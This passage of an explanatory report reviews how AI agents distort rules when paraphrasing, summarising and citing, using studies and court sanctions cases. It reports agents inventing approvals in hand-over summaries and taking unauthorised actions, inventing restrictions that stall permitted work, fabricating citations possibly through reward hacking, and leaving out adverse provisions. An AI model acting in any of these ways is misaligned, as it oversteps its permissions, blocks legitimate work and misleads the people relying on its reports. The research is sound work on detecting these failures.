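The models are also old, and there appears to be no direct replication with 2026 models. The closest evidence on newer models is mixed. In *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 summarised a medical consensus on knee rehabilitation in at most 300 words. Their summaries did not differ significantly from the experts'. But the study used only one consensus and generated each output once, so it could have missed a real difference.

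*Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* found that GPT-5 often overstated the strength of medical evidence. When asked whether an operation on the shoulder blade helps people with muscular dystrophy, it acknowledged that no randomised trials existed but still answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". An agent could make the same mistake by listing the conditions in clause 4.2 correctly but putting them under the heading "Transfer allowed".

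One possible cause is that models overrate sweeping statements. In *Generics in science communication*, models rated scientific conclusions and unqualified general claims more highly than laypeople or experts did.

### Permissions that change when one agent hands over to another

An agent on a long task can fill its context window. A common remedy is compaction, in which the agent writes a summary, the software drops most of the earlier history, and a new instance continues from the summary. If the summary misstates a permission, the new instance may act on the error before any reviewer sees the case.

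In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) measured how often this happens, using synthetic tasks such as removing duplicate customer records, publishing reports and changing code. Each task had a permission ledger listing whether an action on a particular target was allowed, was forbidden or needed confirmation from a named person. An event log recorded any approvals, refusals and withdrawals. Chu could therefore check a summary against a record that did not depend on the model. The successor received only its standing instructions and the summary, not the user's original request.

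A program split each summary into sentences and flagged those that seemed to conflict with the ledger, the log, the rules or the request. Two separate instances of Claude Opus 5.5 then read the flagged summaries, and Chu counted a case only if both confirmed it. An unsupported authorisation treats an action as approved or allowed when the record shows it is not. An unsupported restriction adds a requirement to an action the agent may take freely.

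The table gives the rates on new examples of held-out tasks, which Chu had kept apart from those used to develop the method.

| Model | Summaries | With an unsupported restriction | With an unsupported authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 13 (1.2%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 26 (2.4%) | 14 (1.3%) |

If the AI readers judged correctly, these figures are lower bounds, because they read only flagged summaries and the program missed an unknown number of faulty ones. The AI readers may also have been too strict. In an earlier sample of 60 items, a human reader confirmed six of the seven cases that both AI readers had confirmed, plus 12 that they had not. That person knew the study's hypotheses, but a second human reader also confirmed cases more often than the AI readers did.

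The development tasks produced nine confirmed false authorisations. In eight, the summary either restated an approval to delete one record as covering others or described a pending request as approved. On the held-out tasks, false authorisations more often followed a withdrawn approval or a remark by someone with no authority to approve anything. In one case, Ben Mehta, a character in the task, approved renaming a folder and withdrew his approval two steps later. The summary included the approval but left out the withdrawal.

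To test whether successors acted on such sentences, Chu restored each task to the moment of the handover and ran the successor four times with each version of the summary. Across two sets of held-out runs, successors with the original summary took an unauthorised action in 24 of 120 runs. This fell to 7 when neutral filler replaced the false authorisation, but stayed about the same (25) when filler replaced other sentences. Successors with the full history took no unauthorised actions.

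This is fairly good evidence that a false approval can cause an unauthorised action, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Chu decided to combine the two sets after seeing the results. The improvement came entirely from gpt-oss-20b on four kinds of task, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs.

False restrictions were harder to repair. In the main planned test, successors asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and in 119 with filler, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A follow-up found a larger drop, but depended heavily on a few kinds of task. Many of these restrictions began when the agent asked to publish to the wrong place and was refused. The agent then summarized the refusal as a general need for approval. Without the sentence stating that restriction, the successor still didn't know where it was allowed to publish.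 When Chu rewrote the sentence to state the true permission, confirmation requests fell to 43 of 148 runs, although rule violations rose from 8 to 18.

Vague instructions seem to have contributed too. The agents' standing instructions included "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced this with a sentence limiting the requirement to actions named in the rules or the user's request. On held-out tasks, the share of summaries with a confirmed restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, while agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before. The new sentence suits a company that writes down every approval requirement, but elsewhere it could discourage an agent from asking when it should.

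The two models in the table are small, and larger ones may behave differently. But the problem also occurs beyond small models in artificial tasks. Chu cites an OpenAI report that, in one case during training, a successor followed restrictions its predecessor had invented.

### Summaries of summaries

Drift can build up when each agent works from the previous agent's summary instead of the rule. Clause 4.2 might change like this:

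1. "Health records need the customer's written consent."
2. "Health records need the customer's consent."
3. "The customer should agree before staff share sensitive records."

Each sentence looks like a fair summary of the one before. A checker that compared only neighbouring versions might accept every step, even though the last version omits the written form and the word "health" and no longer states a requirement.

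*ConCise* (2026), a paper on systems that answer questions over several rounds of search, gives a mathematical reason why such losses last. Let Z be a detail of the rule, such as whether consent must be in writing, and let σ1, σ2 and σ3 be successive summaries. If each writer sees only the previous summary and never looks up the detail again, then:

I(Z; σ3) ≤ I(Z; σ2) ≤ I(Z; σ1)

I(Z; σ) measures how much a summary reveals about the detail. That amount can fall but can't rise. A later agent could restore "in writing" only by guessing. *ConCise* avoids repeated loss by adding new conclusions to a list without rewriting the old ones.

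*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tracked how texts changed over 100 rounds. In the main experiment, models translated short English texts into another language and back. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs wrote off a £50,000 car. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. By round 50, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation. A check that only looked for "50,000" would have missed the change from a fine to compensation.

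The researchers also had models rephrase 30 news articles 100 times in English, with instructions to preserve the full meaning. Accuracy still fell steadily and had not clearly levelled off by the end. In the translation test, lower temperatures and stricter prompts reduced the damage. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and few real notes are rewritten anywhere near 100 times.

Losses can begin much sooner, however. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), which also used a chain of 100 retellings, half of the percentages, quotations, durations and hedged language disappeared within one to three rounds. Places, organisations and central figures lasted much longer. Tentative claims often became firm ones. Asking the model to write the final version for a human reader did not restore the lost details. A note changed in this way would still mention the vendor and the security officer,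 but could omit the 30-day limit.

Two other experiments suggest that the first rewrite can cause the most changes in meaning. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) passed claims through five agents in a row. After the first agent, about 75% of the outputs still had the same meaning as the original claim. The next four agents together lowered that share by only 12 percentage points, to about 63%. Over the same four steps, the share of outputs that had drifted or lost the claim rose from 2% to 7%.

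*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested editing instead of summarising. Models made a change to a document and then undid it, ten times in a row, and the researchers measured how closely the result matched the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 19 models, scored 96.8% after the first pair of edits and 80.9% after the tenth. If it had lost 3.2% of the remaining content with every pair, it would have ended at about 72%. An agent should therefore go back to the rule text for each new note, and should still check the note against it.

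According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), repeated rewriting usually settles into one version or a short cycle when the model always picks the most likely next word. The rewriting may drop a rule's qualifying words before it settles, so stable wording doesn't prove that the text is right.

Outright reversals seem to be rare, at least in compaction summaries of coding sessions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) followed 269 requirements into the next summary, and a judge model labeled only three as contradicted. The only other labels were "preserved" and "dropped", so there was no separate label for a requirement that survived in a weaker or broader form, a common form of paraphrase drift.

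### Why paraphrase at all

Sending the manager only the exact words would be the safest way to avoid paraphrase drift, but someone would then have to work out how the three provisions fit together. A paraphrase can explain this in two sentences: "The ordinary records need the security officer's approval. The health records also need each customer's written consent." It uses 17 words instead of 38 and applies the rules to the batch, which no quotation from either document could do.

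This paraphrase also shows the risk, because it no longer mentions the list of approved vendors, which would matter if the vendor changed.

A paraphrase isn't always easier to read. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that models' very short summaries of scientific papers could be harder to read than the original abstracts. None of these experiments measured whether paraphrases save reviewers time, although a manager can probably read two sentences faster than three clauses that refer to each other.

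A sensible compromise is to put the paraphrase beside the original words. The manager can use the paraphrase to understand the case and check the original before relying on a "must", an "or" or a deadline. The note should also include any definition the decision depends on, because the manager can't tell from the words "health records" alone that they include pharmacy orders. If the paraphrase mentions an approval, the note should include the original approval too, so the manager can see which batch it covers.

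An agent could also write its paraphrase from a logical test like the one for a single record. Similarly, *LGMT* starts from a logical formula, changes it only in ways that preserve its meaning, and then puts the result into words. That last step can still introduce errors. An agent would also have to build the formula correctly from the clauses, and the models in NormBench often failed to connect an exception to the right rule.

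## Invented citations and altered quotations

Putting the original words beside a paraphrase protects the manager only if they really are the original words. In the data-sharing case, an agent might write:

Data Sharing Policy 4.2: "Clause 4.1 does not apply to health records, unless the customer has agreed."

The clause number is right, but the policy's actual wording is "has consented in writing". The quotation marks wrongly suggest that the agent copied the sentence from the policy. This is a *misquotation*: words presented as a quotation that do not appear in that form in the cited source. A *fabricated citation* refers to a provision, case or document that does not exist, like clause 4.4 in the earlier example. A *misrepresentation* cites a real source that does not support the claim.

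### Why a model can misquote

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next token is, given everything before it, and then one of them is chosen. If c is the text so far, the probability that the model writes a particular quotation, w1 to wn, is:

P(w1, ..., wn | c) = P(w1 | c) × P(w2 | c, w1) × ... × P(wn | c, w1, ..., wn−1)

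To a language model, an opening quotation mark is part of the text so far. It makes formal wording more likely to follow, because legal writing often puts formal wording in quotation marks, but it doesn't make the model switch from composing text to copying it.

Every extra word is another chance of a mistake. If a model chose the right word 99% of the time (a made-up figure), it would reproduce the 15 words of clause 4.2 exactly in about 86% of attempts, and all 38 words of the three provisions in about 68%. Real mistakes are probably less evenly spread. They should be more common where the source differs from a more familiar phrase, or where a sentence could end early. For example, a model could plausibly stop after "unless the customer has consented" and omit "in writing", because the sentence is already complete.

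How accurately a model quotes a source depends largely on whether the source is in its prompt. A model that quotes from memory relies on what it retained from training. It may reproduce a famous passage that appeared many times in the training data but have only a rough version of an obscure one. It has probably never encountered a company's internal policy. If someone asks it to quote clause 4.2 without supplying the policy, it can only guess at the wording.

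When the policy is in the prompt, the model can copy its exact words. This should make an accurate quotation far more likely, but the model still generates the quotation word by word and could merge two clauses or drop the end of one. The error rates in this section come from tests in which models had to supply the sources themselves, so they don't show how often an agent misquotes a policy it has just read.

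Access to a database does not guarantee accuracy either. Two papers cite the same study of commercial legal research tools, which search for relevant documents before answering. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) lists the study's result of 17% to 33% among rates of fabricated citations, whereas *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gives the same range as the share of incorrect answers. These claims differ because an answer can be wrong without containing an invented citation. On either reading, the tools made errors despite having a database to search.

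### Five kinds of citation error

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) divides citation errors in US court filings into five kinds. A citation in these filings usually gives the case name, the volume and page where the decision begins, and a pinpoint, which is the exact page that supports the claim. The table combines examples from real filings with errors the researchers planted in genuine briefs to test AI checkers. The checkers struggled most with the last three kinds.

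| Error | Example from Liu and colleagues | A similar error in the note to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no real case | A reference to clause 4.4 |
| Mismatched name | A lawyer cited a case called *Tinch* with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | "Security Standard 4.2", although clause 4.2 is in the Data Sharing Policy |
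| Wrong pinpoint | The researchers changed page 514 to page 511 | The need for written consent, attributed to clause 4.1 |
| Verbatim misquote | "Falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions" | "Unless the customer has agreed in writing" |
| Misrepresented content | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving the exact content of a defamatory statement, which the opinion does not discuss | Clause 4.2, cited as allowing a manager to waive consent |

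One citation can contain several of these errors, but the researchers planted only one in each so they could tell which kinds the checkers missed. For the misquotes, they replaced one or two words with synonyms that kept the meaning the same.

Misquotes in real filings can do more damage. Kim's *AI Hallucinations In Court* describes a lawsuit over food supplements in which the plaintiff's lawyers quoted a Washington statute to argue that one defendant counted as a manufacturer because its work included "supplying a component part". Those words are not in the statute, and its definition of "manufacturer" does not cover a company that merely supplies a component. The false quotation would have widened the definition to include a defendant that the real words may leave out.

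Misrepresentation can even reverse a source's meaning. *I've Seen Fake Cites on Both Sides Now (II)* (2026), a post on the US law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces part of the court's order in *Evans v. Robertson*. The plaintiff cited *Mitan v. Campbell* to show that republishing a defamatory statement can give rise to a new claim, but the *Mitan* court had decided that republication does not extend the one-year limit for bringing the claim.

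The defendant in *Evans* made a mistake that is easier to miss. She cited *Everett v. Verizon Wireless* for the rule that the plaintiff must prove that the amount in dispute is large enough for a federal court. In *Everett*, that burden falls on a defendant who wants to move the case to federal court. The citation had the right court and topic, so a reader who only confirmed that *Everett* deals with the amount in dispute would have accepted it. Both litigants had declared that their citations were accurate.

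### How often models invent citations

Liu and colleagues tested whether newer ChatGPT models invent fewer citations. They gave the same 92 prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default in the free version. The prompts asked for legal documents like those in which courts had found invented citations. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener, a free archive of US court opinions, and Westlaw, a subscription database.

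About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The increase is statistically significant (p = 0.001), though one set of 92 prompts can't show that GPT-5.1 is worse at every kind of legal writing. The data also don't cover models released in 2026.

A rate of 6.57% may sound low, but a document usually has many citations. If each had the same independent chance of being false, the chance of at least one false citation among 20 would be:

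1 − (1 − 0.0657)^20 ≈ 0.74

At GPT-4o's rate it would be about 0.22. Errors probably cluster in documents on obscure subjects, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. Half of the cases GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations each in other sources, while the median for one GPT-4o model was 105. Less familiar cases are harder for readers to verify, but citing them does not necessarily lead to more invented citations. GPT-4o had both the most varied citations and the lowest error rate.

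These rates are lower bounds on the share of faulty citations. The researchers counted a citation as false only if it matched no real case or if its name and number belonged to different cases. A citation to a real case counted as correct even if it altered a quotation or claimed the opposite of what the court decided. The experiment therefore covers the first two rows of the table above and leaves out the other three, including the kind of error in the misquoted clause 4.2.

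Another part of the same paper gives some idea of what that count leaves out. The researchers took 300 answers from an earlier dataset in which models had to state a case's main holding (the legal point it decided) from its citation and year. They checked the answers by hand and confirmed only 42 as correct. This is not a fair estimate of how often models get holdings wrong, because the answers came from older models and the researchers wanted examples of misrepresentation for their benchmark. It does show that a model can invent a case's content even when the prompt gives a genuine citation.

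Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations by combining their own search with data from Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a public database of such cases. The number has grown every year, but more people now use models to draft filings and more opponents and judges look for the errors, so the growth doesn't show that models are getting worse. The count is also incomplete because it includes only filings in which somebody noticed the problem.

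### Citations to the wrong rule

Most of this evidence concerns court decisions, but a reviewer of policies and contracts needs citations to provisions. A benchmark by Manrique and colleagues is more relevant because it covers Colombian law, where codes and statutes are the main source of law. Students and a legal team wrote its 1,042 questions, and legal experts reviewed them. Of these, 305 were multiple choice and the rest required a written answer. Fifteen models answered without internet access or other tools.

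Only about half of the legal norms that the models cited were correct. The rest either did not fit the question or did not exist. A separate model did the grading, so the figure includes some grading errors, although the researchers validated that model against human experts.

Scores were much higher on the multiple-choice questions, where Gemini 3.1 Pro got 0.905 out of 1. No model scored above 0.45 for factual correctness on the written answers. The two scores measure different things, and a careful answer can lose marks for omitting a point the experts included. Even so, a model that can recognise the right rule among four options may not be able to name it unaided, so a company that tests an agent with multiple-choice questions about its policy could overestimate the quality of the notes the agent will write.

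Random word choice is also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers ran the experiment at temperature 0. The clause number the model rates most likely can still be wrong.

A reference to a real but irrelevant clause may be harder for a manager to catch than an invented one. A manager who looks for clause 4.4 in the policy will see that it doesn't exist. But if the note cites clause 4.1 for the consent requirement, the manager will find a clause about sharing records with vendors and may not notice that it doesn't mention consent.

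Manrique and colleagues also found a negative correlation (−0.46) between scores for how well an answer addressed the question and scores for whether it was right. So a direct answer that cites an article number is no safer than a hesitant one, and on these questions it may have been less safe.

### Whether asking for sources makes it worse

Many users ask for sources hoping to make an answer more reliable. Naboulsi tested whether such requests lead models to invent more citations, and whether training methods contribute. He registered his predictions and methods in advance, which limited his freedom to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

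His 900 questions covered US case law, scientific papers and medicine. A third had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure sources, and a third had no correct source. Any citation a model gave for the last group was therefore false.

The first 12 models in the study came from different training stages of three open-weight model families. A *base model* has learned only to continue text. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant, for example by showing it good answers and rewarding the responses that people prefer. Naboulsi could separate the effect of post-training from other differences between models by comparing stages of the same family.

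Asking for citations sharply raised the fabrication rate of post-trained models but not that of the three original base models, which fabricated less when asked. Naboulsi reports the gap between the two changes:

(change in post-trained models) − (change in base models) = 47.8 percentage points

The 47.8 points are the difference between the change in post-trained models' fabrication rate and the change in base models' rate, so the post-trained rate did not necessarily rise by that much. For example, a hypothetical rise of 40 points in post-trained models and a fall of 7.8 in base models would give the same result. When Naboulsi added three more models, the gap narrowed to 41.5 points. One of them, a base model with 72 billion parameters, fabricated more when asked for citations, so the fall in the other base models may not be a general pattern.

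Asking for citations also tends to produce a longer answer, with more room for mistakes. Naboulsi therefore compared this request with a prompt that asked for a similarly long answer but no citations. Asking for citations still had an additional effect of 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 points in the one he had registered. The direction is the same in both, but the size depends on how he processed the data.

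Post-training raised the overall fabrication rate from 4.8% in base models to 56.7%. Part of the difference may be that base models cite less often, so the lower rate doesn't make them good sources of references.

One explanation is that training rewards answers that appear well supported. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, such as how many there were, but not on whether they were real. The model scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they had more citations. A human rater who doesn't look anything up could make the same mistake, and a model trained on that rater's preferences would learn to add references whether or not they exist.

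Naboulsi also draws on an argument by Kalai and colleagues that ordinary tests encourage guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. This would apply to clause numbers as well as facts. When Naboulsi's prompt explicitly allowed models to abstain, almost none did.

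But the experiment doesn't establish that rewards cause models to invent citations. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on the questions that most encouraged it, and the results did not show this, even with the extra models. He acknowledges that post-trained models may just be following the instruction to provide citations. To find out, a researcher would have to change the reward during training and see whether the fabrication rate changes.

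A language model searched the web for each citation to judge whether it was real. Its searches became less reliable during the study, so it sometimes failed to confirm works that exist, and some of the reported rates are too high. Only one person labelled the citations that Naboulsi used to check the model's judgments. The models tested were all open-weight, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, and leading commercial models may respond differently.

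Telling an agent to "cite the clause for every statement" is reasonable when the policy is in the prompt, because the agent can look for the clause. Without the policy, the agent may be unable to do this. A loaded question such as "Which clause lets me waive consent?" increases the risk of an invented citation, because it implies that such a clause exists when none does. Adding "If no clause supports this, write that you found none" at least gives the agent another way to comply, although the models in this study rarely took it.

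### A repealed subsection in Illinois

A court decision of July 28, 2026, *Scott v. Illinois Human Rights Commission*, shows how a quotation from a statute can be wrong in several ways at once. A woman had complained of racial discrimination at work, and the commission upheld the dismissal of her complaint because she had not submitted a federal agency's decision within 30 days of receiving it (Illinois State Bar Association, *Scott v. Illinois Human Rights Commission*, 2026).

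A lawyer who admitted using ChatGPT on a case filed briefs with ten false citations. *The Rising Cost of AI-Hallucinated Citations* (Oprysko, 2026) lists four fabrications of statutory language, one non-existent case, three false quotations attributed to real cases, and two real cases that did not support the lawyer's claims. One of his arguments rested on a requirement that the statute does not contain. When the court ordered him to explain the errors, his response contained new ones. The Volokh Conspiracy's *We Do Not Know Why Attorney Cole Feels Compelled to Rush out* (2026) reproduces the court's analysis of one footnote about when a discrimination charge must be dismissed.

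| In the footnote | In the statute |
|---|---|
| A reference to subsection (D)(2)(a) | The legislature removed this subsection from January 1, 2008 |
| A quotation about "substantial evidence", placed in subsection (D)(2) | The language about substantial evidence is in subsection (D)(3) |
| "There is a lack of substantial evidence" | "There is no substantial evidence" |
| The phrase "questions of credibility", also placed in subsection (D)(2) | The phrase last appeared in a version in force until July 25, 2005 |

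The third error hardly changes the meaning, since "a lack of" and "no" mean nearly the same thing here. Citing the wrong subsection would take up some of a reader's time. The first and last errors differ because they refer to law that once existed. Liu and colleagues have no separate category for such errors, perhaps because legislatures amend statutes, while the text of a court decision stays the same.

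It is unclear whether ChatGPT wrote the footnote, but a model could easily make the same mistake, since old versions of a law remain in books and judgments and on websites long after the legislature has changed it. The same can happen with company policies. If last year's edition of clause 4.2 ended at "unless the customer has consented", an agent that found the old file could copy it word for word and still mislead the manager. A quotation from a rule therefore needs the date or version of the text as well as the clause number.

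The court fined the lawyer $1,500 for each of the ten false citations, or $15,000 in all. He had proposed $1,000 for the non-existent case and $500 for each of the other errors. An earlier court had fined a fabricated quotation $1,000 and a non-existent case $500. The judges in *Scott* chose a flat rate because they saw "no meaningful difference" between the types of error, all of which misstate the law and waste the time of the court and the other side.

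That makes sense for a penalty, but the errors are not equally easy to find. Searching for the title is often enough to expose a non-existent case, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support a claim.

### Removing the quotation marks

In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery, a lawyer used a generative AI tool to draft and condense arguments in a brief. His opponents pointed out that it contained fabricated quotations and inaccurate statements of law, and he filed a corrected version the next day. In her July 1 order, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) found that he had deleted the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases.

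In one example she gives, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that people who manage a company on others' behalf nearly always have a financial interest aligned with the company's. That idea appears nowhere in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit. Without the quotation marks, the brief no longer presented the sentence as the court's words, but it still attributed the idea to the court.

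In its opinion of November 13, the court rejected the lawyer's defence that the cited authorities were real and supported his arguments. According to Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026), the judge held that it was not enough to delete the quotation marks and "leave a fabricated legal synthesis in place". A lawyer who learns of such errors must go back to the decisions and correct what the brief claims about them. The judge fined him $2,500 but did not sanction his firm, which had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output.

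In *Dixon v. Cartagena*, a New York case, a lawyer did not dispute that on 17 occasions he had put words in quotation marks that differed from those in the cited cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Shows "Complete Disregard for His Ethical Obligations…"* (2026) reports that he called these passages "paraphrase or compression" and said they faithfully stated what the courts had held.

Lawyers often paraphrase, but readers expect words in quotation marks to be exactly those of the source. The magistrate judge was "deeply troubled" and noted that the lawyer had told another court a year earlier that he understood this rule. Even if all 17 passages had been fair summaries, the quotation marks would have made readers less likely to ask whether a qualifying word was missing.

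To correct its misquotation of clause 4.2, an agent would have to return to the policy and restore "consented in writing". Deleting only the quotation marks would leave "unless the customer has agreed", and the manager could still think a phone call was enough. Clause 4.4 has no true wording to restore, so the agent would have to delete the sentence and any advice based on it, and tell the manager that the policy gives no power to waive consent.

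## Quoting one provision without the one that conflicts with it

A note can pass every check on its quotations and still lead the manager to the wrong decision. The last of the four faulty notes does this by leaving out Standard 7.3. A program that searches the Data Sharing Policy for the quoted words of clause 4.1 will find them, and so will a person who opens the policy at that clause.

Staff can obey both Clause 4.1 and Standard 7.3, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. But Clause 4.1 alone suggests "yes" for the ordinary records in this batch, and Standard 7.3 changes that to "not yet". A *contrary provision* is any provision that changes the answer a reader would take from the quoted one. Unlike an exception in the same clause, it has its own number and may be in a document that the manager never opens.

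### Legal standards for partial quotation

Lawyers have long objected to this practice. Celsus, a Roman jurist of the early second century, wrote that it is improper to judge or advise from one small part of a law without examining the whole. His sentence survives in the Digest (1.3.24), a collection of legal writings issued by the emperor Justinian in 533. An agent that had read only clause 4.1 would fail this test, however accurately it quoted the clause. But Celsus was writing about a single law, and Standard 7.3 is in a separate document. For the note, "the whole" has to mean all the governing rules, and the agent must read them before it answers. Celsus also does not say how much of the law an adviser must pass on.

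Rule 106 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence deals with that second question. If one party introduces part of a statement in court, the other party may require the introduction of any other part, or any other statement, "that in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". The rule's drafters worried that words taken out of context can mislead, and that a correction later in the trial may not repair the damage. Rule 106 covers evidence, so it applies to the note only by analogy. It would put Standard 7.3 next to clause 4.1, even though they are in different documents. However, the rule relies on an opponent who knows what is missing, and the manager has none, so the agent would have to add the missing provision itself.

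US states base their ethics rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Under Model Rule 3.3(a)(2), a lawyer must not knowingly fail to tell a court about legal authority in the controlling jurisdiction that the lawyer knows is directly adverse to the client's position, if the other side has not disclosed it. The lawyer may still argue that the authority doesn't apply. An agent under the same duty would have to include Standard 7.3 even if it considered the approval a formality, but it could explain why it thought so.

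The model rule covers only authority the lawyer knows about. It would apply to an agent that read Standard 7.3 and left it out, but not to one whose search never returned it. The remedy also depends on why the provision is missing.

### When the search misses the provision

Many systems don't give the model every document in full. They use *retrieval*, which splits the documents into short passages and passes on only those that seem relevant to the question. A keyword search scores each passage by the words it shares with the question. A semantic search turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares them:

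s(q, c) = f(φ(q), φ(c))

Here q is the question, c is a passage, φ turns text into numbers, and f measures how similar two sets of numbers are. The score measures how closely a passage resembles the question, not whether it changes the answer. The question "May staff share customer records with an approved vendor?" has almost the same words as clause 4.1. Standard 7.3 is about storage, regions and the security officer, and shares little with the question except "customer record", a phrase that may appear in dozens of other clauses.

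Cross-references cause a similar problem. One Danish provision bars appeals to another authority against a municipal board's decisions under subsection 1. Someone who asks whether they can appeal a decision on six months of home support needs this provision, but only subsection 1 mentions support.

Jalocha and Michelsen (2026), in *CRAwLeR*, a student thesis at the IT University of Copenhagen, built a test from such cases. They took seven long Danish laws and seven Polish ones, most of them on similar subjects so that many passages would look alike. They then followed these steps:

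1. A program split the laws into passages and picked out those that refer to another passage.
2. A language model received a passage and the text it refers to, and wrote a question that should require both to find the right passage.
3. The researchers removed any question for which an ordinary keyword or semantic search already ranked the right passage near the top.
4. The model checked the remaining questions and rejected those that had no answer or didn't need the reference.

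This left 158 questions from 3,111 Danish candidates and 300 from 4,299 Polish ones. Ordinary searches fail on nearly all of them by design, so the test measures how much a better method can recover.

The method they tested, introduced by the AI company Anthropic, has a model describe how each passage fits into its document and adds that description to the passage before searching. With these descriptions, semantic search ranked the right passage in the top ten for 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones, compared with 39% and 47% for keyword search. The right passage came first in fewer than one in five cases with either type of search.

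These figures don't show how often retrieval fails on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only hard ones. Some of the questions were also faulty. Jalocha and Michelsen read 28 in each language and judged 24 of the Danish and 22 of the Polish questions sound. But the results do show that, even with a fairly expensive improvement, retrieval still misses many provisions that depend on a cross-reference.

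The descriptions were the main weakness. When a smaller model wrote them, semantic search fell to 40% on the Danish questions and 42% on the Polish ones, while using a weaker search model made almost no difference. In one example, a Danish law lets the municipal board allocate vacant homes for elderly people, except where another section applies. The description, written to help the search, had the same fault as the notes it was meant to improve. It covered the waiting list and the order of allocation but left out the exception, which the question asked about.

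#### Following cross-references

A program can record which provisions each clause refers to and which provisions refer to it. When the agent retrieves clause 4.1, the program also fetches clause 4.2, the exception that refers to it. The program has to track references in both directions because clause 4.1 doesn't refer to clause 4.2.

Fetching linked provisions takes little work once the program can recognise the references, which legal texts usually make explicit. Jalocha and Michelsen used the same links to build their questions, but did not test whether fetching the linked text improves a system's answers. The amount of text grows quickly when the program also follows references from the provisions it has just fetched. If every provision links to five others, one step adds five passages and two steps add as many as 30. Jalocha and Michelsen stopped at one step when generating questions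 because longer chains often added noise and the model didn't use them reliably.

Adding a description to each passage takes more computing. In a test by a rival method's developers, it took about 1.9 seconds per document, roughly 120 times as long as their method. A company only has to do this when it adds or changes a document, so the extra time matters less for a policy that changes once a year. In Anthropic's tests on material such as code, fiction and scientific papers, the descriptions reduced failed semantic searches by 35%.

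Neither method reliably finds Standard 7.3. No reference connects it with clause 4.1, and the model that describes it is given only the Security Standard, so the description may not mention data sharing. A company with short policies can avoid this problem by putting all the relevant documents in the prompt, though the agent may still leave the provision out.

### When the agent has the provision but leaves it out

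An agent asked to send a batch may write its note to get the transfer approved, much as a lawyer writes for a client. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) tested whether assigning a model a role changes what it includes in a summary. Two models, OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, summarised 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal law and half in private law. The models summarised each criminal case as a judge, as a prosecutor, as a defence lawyer and with no role. In the private law cases, lawyers for the two parties replaced the prosecutor and defence lawyer.

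Other models then listed the facts and legal reasoning in each decision, labelled them as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to one side, and checked which ones the summary included. The measure of bias is:

(share of favourable points included) − (share of unfavourable points included)

A summary that includes 60% of the favourable facts and 55% of the unfavourable ones would score +5 percentage points. The table gives the average scores for criminal cases, where a positive score favours the defence. Each cell lists the result from the GPT-4o evaluator first, then the one from DeepSeek.

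| Role in the prompt | Facts | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No role | +4.7 / +4.8 | −4.4 / −6.1 |
| Judge | +2.6 / +3.0 | −7.1 / −9.7 |
| Prosecutor | +0.1 / +1.9 | −9.3 / −10.5 |
| Defence lawyer | +1.2 / +4.1 | −2.5 / −3.6 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that models select content to suit their role even when the prompt asks for balance, but their figures give this only limited support. On facts, the defence lawyer's summaries were one or two points more favourable to the defence than the prosecutor's, and summaries written without an assigned role favoured the defence even more. On legal reasoning, the gap was about seven points with both evaluators, but scores also varied by four to seven points between versions of the analysis. The private-law results were weaker, and on reasoning the two evaluators disagreed about which lawyer's summaries favoured the plaintiff more.

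The instructions to be balanced also applied to only some of the roles. The judge was told to be impartial and the prosecutor to consider evidence for both sides, but the defence lawyer was told to present arguments for the client and rebut likely objections, so a one-sided summary was partly a result of following the prompt. The judge's scores may also be negative simply because the prosecution won 57% of the criminal cases, and a summary has to explain why the winning side won.

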